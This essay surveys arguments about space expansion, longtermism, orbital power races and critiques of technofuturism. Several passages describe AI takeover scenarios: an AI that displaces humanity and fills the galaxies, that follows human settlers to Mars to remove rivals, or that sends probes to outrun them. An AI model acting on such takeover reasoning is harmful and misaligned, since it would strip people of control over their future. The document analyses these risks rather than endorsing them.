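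An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the galaxies empty, at least until another intelligent species evolved or arrived, but an AI that displaced humanity might fill them. The loss would then depend on what the AI filled them with.

Suppose a future under human control is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth zero. If the AI made only paperclips, preventing the takeover would gain 100, as much as deflecting the asteroid. If the AI built a flourishing civilization worth 60, preventing the takeover would gain only 40. If it created suffering as bad as our future would have been good, preventing the takeover would gain 200. The paperclips would also be worse than the asteroid if alien civilizations would otherwise have used some of the galaxies the AI took, and used them well.

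Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a takeover by an AI that cares somewhat about people. The AI leaves them a flourishing, self-governing Earth and takes everything outside the solar system. For the people alive at the time, this would be far better than extinction by asteroid. For a total utilitarian, Earth's survival would add little to the total value of the future, which would depend almost entirely on what the AI did elsewhere. Forethought concludes that it is worth trying to give AI good values even if attempts to control it might fail.

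*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* reports Michael Garrett's proposal that we see no signs of other civilizations because AI may cause them to collapse before they are securely established on more than one planet. But an AI that outlived its makers could spread in their place, so the proposal explains an empty galaxy only if the AI usually perishes too or stays at home.

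Even if people remain in control of AI, it matters which people do. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep restaffing itself from that copy, which would make lock-in much easier. If space probes carried the same AI, a government that would once have lasted decades could shape other galaxies.

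### Races for the solar system

Whoever first used the solar system's resources could become dominant without fighting anyone. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a country that collected even a small part of the rest would have far more energy than all others combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia's growth. Russia used better weapons to expand its territory fiftyfold from the mid-1500s to 1900, and it still benefits from that land.

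They think early settlers could also hold other star systems indefinitely. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and a defender could surround its star with dust that would destroy fast ships. They admit they know of no standard analysis of the question.

An account from the effective altruism movement describes three stages at which one group might take control of the long-term future. It could happen on Earth through AI or self-replicating machines, in the solar system through a Dyson swarm, or later in the galaxy through interstellar settlement. Its guess is that the contest on Earth determines about 70 percent of the outcome and the contest for the Sun about 30 percent. It gives the galactic stage almost no weight because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving the solar system.

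In the author's model, a rival who started building a swarm four years after the leader would need about 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. The author expects a swarm to take 20 to 60 years to build, but describes this range as a subjective opinion.

One critic objected that growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone needed to go to space. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so energy use could double about 13 times before reaching that amount. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio, but the ratio rises if growth keeps accelerating. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, a fixed head start makes the leader's economy 20 times as large as the follower's at one point and about 150 times later.

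The author replied that growth on Earth would eventually reach a limit, while growth in space could continue, and that a leader in space might shut rivals out or seize and defend the best resources. The author also accepted that the contest for the Sun might matter little. The objection seems strong if one country pulls far ahead, since a country a hundred times richer than its rivals would hardly need the Sun to dominate them. Space matters more if two powers grow at about the same pace on Earth, because the first to expand beyond it could break the tie.

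### Who can get to orbit

SpaceX, an American company, currently launches most of what reaches orbit. The Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX says it has launched more than 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. In a podcast from Forethought (2026), released in November, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could raise the American share to around 99 percent once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could use that lead to lock rivals out of space.

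A large share of launches alone would not stop anyone else from launching, but weapons might. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from an American foreign policy institute, describes plans for a missile defense system with orbital interceptors that could hit missiles while their engines are still burning. These could in principle also hit a rocket carrying satellites. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney sees such conflict as a reason to avoid expanding into space at all.

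Companies are already planning to put AI computing in orbit, where sunlight is stronger and nearly constant. In June, SpaceX presented a satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing power and plans for up to a million of them, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Google and others have similar projects. A million such satellites would use 120 billion watts, about one percent of humanity's present energy use.

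SpaceX delivered about 2,200 tons to orbit in 2025. At that rate, launching a million satellites would take about 450 years, even if each weighed only one ton. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* therefore treats the idea as dependent on Starship cutting launch costs to around $100 per kilogram or less. American spaceports are also already strained, according to an industry assessment described in Ex Terra's *U.S. Launch Capacity Could Fall Short as Satellite Demand Surges* (2026). Launch capacity would matter much less once factories in space could use material from asteroids or the Moon, so the American lead may be most valuable before then.

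### Rules made in advance

Forethought proposes delaying large-scale use of space resources until there has been time to decide who should have them. Countries could ban some uses outright or require international approval for them. The limits could also apply only after an intelligence explosion had begun or once the space economy had reached one percent of the size of Earth's. New space laws could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Because nobody yet knows how best to divide resources on the scale of a galaxy, any such rule could expire after perhaps 20 years unless governments renewed it.

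A conditional rule requires little of anyone today, which should make it easier to accept. But it might leave little time to act. If the space economy doubled every six months while Earth's did not grow, it would go from one percent of the size of Earth's to the same size in a little over three years. Forethought's example of successful temporary rules is Intelsat, an international satellite network founded under interim agreements. Its members took four years to negotiate permanent agreements and bring them into force. Governments would therefore have to settle the details, including how to check compliance, well before the space economy reached the threshold.

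Agreement may also be easier to reach early, while several countries still think they could lose the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a clear ban in international law on seizing resources for exclusive use would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could. American policy is currently very permissive about private extraction, and it is unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space.

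### Whether an AI would expand

All of this assumes that an advanced AI, or a civilization run by one, would want more space. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) doubts this, questioning whether advanced civilizations would expand at all. Six years earlier he had calculated how many lives would be lost with each century of delay, but that was an estimate of what expansion could achieve.

Ćirković contrasts an "Empire-State", which spreads from star to star, with a "City-State", which stays compact and uses its resources ever more efficiently. Evolution gave living things the urge to reproduce and to fill every available habitat. Minds that lived on computers would have no genes to pass on, and he thinks they would lose most of these urges. They would also have a reason to stay close together, because signals take time to travel. A message would take about 100,000 years to cross a computer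 the size of the galaxy.

A dying star would not force them to leave either. Fusion converts less than one percent of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković notes that the remnant's gravity holds at least ten times as much. But a civilization that wanted as much computation as possible could use its own star efficiently and also collect energy from the Milky Way's more than one hundred billion others. His argument works best for minds whose goals a single star can satisfy.

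Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI would reject galactic expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, published in June, replies that a rational civilization would still want backups. It gives the condition

$$pV>c$$

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that destroys a civilization living in one place, *V* is the value of its survival, and *c* is the cost of the backups. The cost would be tiny. A ten-kilogram probe traveling at one percent of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, and one launch a year for ten thousand years would cover every star system within a hundred light years. The condition assumes that the backups would work. If they had only a one percent chance of restoring the civilization, the left side would be a hundred times smaller, though it might still exceed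 the cost.

The expansion predicted in this paper would be slow and hard to see. Probes would make only a few copies of themselves, use little energy and leave most material alone. Such a civilization could be present throughout the galaxy and still leave nearly all the starlight unused, which Bostrom would count as waste.

Armstrong and Sandberg think that some group would expand even if most people preferred to stay home. Utilitarians, religious movements or dissidents might leave, and a government that wanted to stop them might send police probes everywhere first. This argument depends on there being a variety of groups, or at least a fear of rivals. It is much weaker if a single AI has taken over, because only that AI's goals would count. Even an AI with modest goals might occupy other galaxies to keep potential enemies out of them. But if it was content with one star and feared no rivals,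 the other galaxies would stay empty, just as they would if an asteroid had wiped out humanity.

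## Space expansion in critical accounts of technofuturism

People wanted to settle space long before anyone calculated how many lives would be lost by delaying it. In *Supervivencia de la humanidad, transhumanismo y conquista espacial*, Missa (2024) traces this wish from the first rocket theorists to today's billionaires. His main subject is transhumanism, the movement to change human beings and lengthen their lives through technology. In his account, transhumanists extend the fear of their own deaths to the whole species. He writes that they look to medicine to keep themselves alive and see settling space as one way to keep humanity from dying out.

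### From the cosmists to Musk

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of rocket theory, learned philosophy from Nikolai Fedorov, a leading cosmist. The cosmists expected science to free humanity from nature's limits, defeat death and conquer space. People credit Tsiolkovsky with saying that Earth is humanity's cradle, but that nobody spends a whole life in a cradle. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined altered humans living in orbiting spheres while unaltered humans kept the Earth.

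The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill turned such visions into an engineering proposal in 1974. He wanted to start with about 2,000 people in a rotating cylinder, whose spin would imitate gravity, and he thought it would take about 15 years to establish. Polluting industry could then move off Earth. He also estimated that space could hold at least 20,000 times the population of his day, or about 80 trillion people. This argument from scale came almost thirty years before Bostrom's, although Bostrom's estimate for biological people in our supercluster is about a billion times larger. O'Neill used his figure to argue that growth did not have to stop, and did not derive a moral priority from it.

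The Extropians, an early transhumanist group, combined space settlement with the search for immortality. Their founder, Max More, complained in 1988 that people were still stuck on Earth so long after the Moon landing. Another transhumanist pioneer had renamed himself FM-2030 because he expected that by 2030 people would move between planets and have an excellent chance of living forever, though nobody yet lives beyond low Earth orbit.

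Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2016 that humanity must spread to other planets or eventually face extinction on Earth. Jeff Bezos, who founded the rocket company Blue Origin, prefers habitats like O'Neill's to a colony on Mars. Missa adds that governments have other motives, including resources and military power.

This history is a reason to treat Bostrom's argument with care, because people who already long to go to space may too easily accept an argument for going. It does not show that his premises are false, since readers can assess them without knowing about Tsiolkovsky.

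### A duty to Earth or to the cosmos

Missa focuses mainly on the ethics of expansion. He contrasts transhumanists with the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that we must act so that genuinely human life can continue on Earth. Jonas feared that technology might wipe out humanity or change what a human being is. He recommended letting fear guide us when we judge new technology.

Missa suggests that a transhumanist or longtermist might rewrite Jonas's duty to say that we must act so that human or posthuman life can continue on Earth and in the cosmos. This changes both where life should continue and whose life counts. Jonas's original duty would fail if unmodified people lived on Mars but nobody were left on Earth, even though the people on Mars would still be human in his sense. It would also fail if everyone stayed on Earth but became a digital mind, because nobody would then be human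 in that sense.

Both versions of the duty concern survival, while Bostrom's argument concerns scale. Ten billion people living securely on Earth would satisfy Jonas's version, and a few lasting settlements would satisfy the revised one. For Bostrom, humanity could survive in all those places and still lose almost everything it might have achieved. His argument for leaving Earth would therefore still apply if Earth became perfectly safe and survival were no longer a reason to go. Missa describes longtermism as a utilitarian philosophy that seeks to maximize humanity's potential, but the space advocates he discusses speak mostly of survival.

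Missa also sees a danger in making survival the highest goal. The French doctor Henri Laborit proposed a society organized like a living body, in which each person would act as if for the species. Missa distrusts this because totalitarian societies also put the whole before its parts. He thinks transhumanists have dropped Laborit's model, but notes that Bostrom sees a need for much stronger preventive policing and global governance to protect civilization from dangerous inventions. Someone who gives survival absolute priority may struggle to say where such policing should stop.

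But Missa sides with his late colleague Gilbert Hottois, a Belgian philosopher of technology, who objected that by "nature" Jonas meant only nature on Earth, a tiny part of the cosmos. Hottois also thought migration was as much a part of human nature as settling down. Missa therefore considers it unimaginative to confine humanity's long-term future to one planet.

Hottois is equally doubtful that anyone can plan that future. Missa (2022) explains why in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois*. It is already hard to predict what inventions present science will produce. Later inventions will depend on knowledge nobody has yet, and they may change the people who use them. Hottois liked to ask what would become of humanity in a million years, but thought the question had no satisfactory answer. He expected our distant descendants to differ from us as much as we differ from the life of the Paleozoic era, which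 ended about 250 million years ago. He favored a modest and prudent transhumanism over a utopian one.

This uncertainty weakens the case for preventing extinction less than it weakens plans for improving the far future. Extinction would leave us without descendants, whatever they might have been like. But Bostrom also has to assume that their lives would be good, and Hottois doubted that our moral concepts could judge beings so unlike us. If he was right, we cannot be confident that a galaxy full of them would be better than an empty one. A longtermist can reply that some choices improve the odds of a good future even if we cannot fully predict it, but that reply is weaker for attempts to give posthumans particular values.

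### What a second settlement would survive

The survival argument is that if people live in two places, a disaster in one need not kill everyone. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1994 that humanity would be safer the more worlds it inhabited, and the astronomer Martin Rees also recommended expansion to reduce the risk of extinction. Musk's list of dangers includes a giant meteorite, volcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and a third world war.

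The second settlement has to be self-sufficient. A Mars base that imported medicine or computer chips could outlive Earth only until its stocks ran out. Even a fully independent settlement would protect against some dangers much better than others. Ord's *The precipice* gives rough estimates of the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe within a century:

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Would an independent Mars settlement survive? |
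|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes, unless the war reached Mars |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Perhaps |
| Hostile AI | 1 in 10 | Probably not |

The journey to Mars usually takes more than six months, so most diseases would become apparent on the way. An attacker could still design a disease that takes longer to appear or send one deliberately.

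Suppose each settlement has a chance *p* per century of being destroyed by a local disaster, and there is a chance *q* of a disaster that destroys them all. With *n* settlements, the chance of extinction is

$$q+(1-q)p^n$$

If we treat Ord's figures as chances of destruction and AI as the only shared danger, *q* is 10 percent and *p* is about 3.5 percent. A second settlement then lowers the risk from 13.2 to 10.1 percent, and further settlements hardly lower it. If engineered diseases also reach every settlement, the second one lowers the risk only from 13.2 to 13.0 percent.

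A hostile AI would be hard to escape by moving to Mars. It could reach the planet by radio in about 3 to 22 minutes, and people there would depend on computers for their air. An AI that wanted to remove possible rivals would have a reason to follow them, and it might even prefer to live there. Adrien (2026), in *Une civilisation IA pourrait préférer quitter la Terre*, points out that Earth suits people but that an independent AI might choose environments we consider hostile.

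People who moved to another star would be farther from an AI but not necessarily safe from it. A crewed ship traveling at a tenth of light speed would need 100 years to reach a star ten light years away. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, traveling at half the speed of light, would need 20. An AI could therefore launch a probe almost 80 years after the people left, and the probe would still arrive first.

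The refuge argument is stronger over longer periods. Ord puts the total risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that constant rate, humanity would have about a 10 percent chance of going extinct from natural causes within 100,000 years, and about a 63 percent chance within a million. An independent settlement could eventually remove much of this risk. But these figures give little reason to hurry, and a settlement that took a century to become independent would come too late for most of the dangers in the table.

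### Whether expansion creates its own dangers

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that space expansion would make humanity less safe. According to Missa, Deudney predicts more violence, inequality and oppression, and fears that unrestrained expansion would lead to "astrocide", the destruction of Earth from space, and to human extinction. He describes Earth as an oasis and wants an international agreement that strictly limits expansion.

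Anyone who learned to move asteroids for mining could also learn to aim them at Earth. An asteroid one kilometer across that struck Earth at 20 kilometers per second would release about as much energy as 75,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons. Astronomers might see one coming years ahead, but stopping it would require similar technology, which the defenders could also misuse.

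Deudney's prediction conflicts with an EA Forum commenter's reply to Thorstad that 10²⁰ people would be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰. Both could be right at different times. In the first centuries of settlement, most people would still live on Earth, within reach of new weapons, and the settlements might be too weak to survive alone. The commenter's point would apply only much later, once humanity had spread widely enough. A longtermist would have to ask whether humanity is likely to survive the early period, and whether a world government or treaty could make it safer.

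Bostrom's reasoning supports part of Deudney's proposal. With a billion years available, a thousand-year ban would be worthwhile if it raised humanity's chance of surviving by more than about one part in a million. But a permanent ban would give up nearly all the value Bostrom hopes for. Someone who thinks a temporary ban would be hard to lift would therefore need stronger evidence of danger before supporting it.

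Deudney's objection is political, and it assumes that expansion is at least partly feasible, because bases must be built before anyone can attack Earth from them. It does not depend on permanent settlements being possible, though, since uncrewed machines might be enough to move an asteroid.

### Becker's attack and Ćirković's reply

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks the physics as well as the ethics and politics of a future in which trillions of people live in space, practically immortal and served by superintelligent AI. His publisher's summary names Musk, Bezos and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who promote this future. It calls such visions "wildly implausible and often profoundly immoral" and accuses technology billionaires of deciding everyone's future for them.

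A skeptic about the feasibility of space colonization could point to Mars. Its atmospheric pressure is less than one percent of Earth's, its air contains almost no oxygen, its average temperature is about −60 °C, and its soil contains toxic salts. Even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would have oceans and breathable air. People who could build sealed farms on Mars could build them more cheaply under a mountain on Earth, and such a shelter would protect against many of the same disasters.

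These facts weaken the plan for a refuge on Mars much more than they weaken the longtermist argument. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would carry no people, so they would not need breathable air. To show that sending such probes is impossible, a critic would have to show that machines cannot copy themselves from raw rock, or that probes cannot survive the journey and stop at their destination. The claim that billionaires will soon live among trillions of people in space is much easier to dismiss than the claim that some machine will leave the solar system in the next million years.

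Even if all the engineering worked, the question of whose interests the vision serves would remain. Oblin (2024), in *Le spectacle futuriste de la conquête spatiale masque la fuite en avant*, calls space conquest a futuristic spectacle that hides a headlong rush into technology. A billionaire's motives matter if the same person would own the rockets and write the rules, though they cannot make Bostrom's arithmetic wrong. Longtermists who worry about lock-in have their own reasons to object to one person doing both.

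In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) calls Becker's book a highly polemical and ideologically charged pamphlet. He thinks Becker aims his strongest criticism at three "pillars of future-oriented thinking": the study of existential risk, the role of technology in society, and human space settlement. He says that, in a cartoonish simplification, one could treat the last two as somewhat optional, but never the study of existential risk, because people must survive to have whatever future Becker wants.

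This reply is effective against anyone who dismisses extinction as a concern, but it does not justify space settlement, because a person can work to prevent pandemics and still think that trillions of people in space are a fantasy.

Ćirković also reviews *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) by the critic Adam Kirsch, who says that no organic life form will ever be durable enough for interstellar travel. Ćirković objects that Kirsch gives no argument for this and ignores decades of technical books on starflight. That is a fair criticism of Kirsch's confidence, but those books do not prove that people could survive the trip.

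Kirsch fears that transhumanists want a world without us. Ćirković answers that new forms of life do not have to eliminate older ones. Simple cells kept thriving after complex cells evolved, and birds prospered alongside mammals. He therefore rejects the idea that AI, if it is the next step in evolution, must exterminate humanity. His examples show that replacement is not inevitable, but they concern very large groups of species, and humanity is only one. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and the Neanderthals disappeared after our own species spread into their territory.

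### The word "colonization"

Other critics see the same plans as imperialist or neocolonial. Supporters have often invited the comparison. At O'Neill's 1974 conference, some participants compared space colonization to the colonization of America, and O'Neill told *The New York Times* that there was plenty of room to colonize without shooting any Indians.

His remark contains the usual defense of the word, which is that settlers would not drive anyone out because, as far as we know, nobody lives on Mars or in the asteroid belt. This is a strong reply to the charge that space settlement would repeat the worst crime of colonialism. It is weaker if Mars has microbes, and it would fail in any galaxy that already had inhabitants. A group coordinated by Frank Tavares of NASA's Ames Research Center argued in 2020 that people outside science should help decide how to treat possible alien life. It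 also asked space agencies and scientists to reconsider the ethics of using local resources and altering other worlds.

Colonial powers also competed with one another and controlled their own settlers. The political scientist Bleddyn Bowen argues that the main purpose of space conquest is military and economic power on Earth. NASA's 2020 description of Artemis, its Moon program, partly supports his view. It said a central aim was to extend America's geostrategic and economic sphere to the Moon with international and private partners. Settlers in space might have little freedom, because a worker on Mars who quarreled with the company that supplied the air could not simply leave.

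These objections are ethical and political, and they apply whether or not settlement is physically possible. Many writers now prefer "settlement" to "colonization", which avoids the association with empire. Changing the term does not resolve who may claim an asteroid, or whether people born on Mars could overrule the company or government that sent their parents there.
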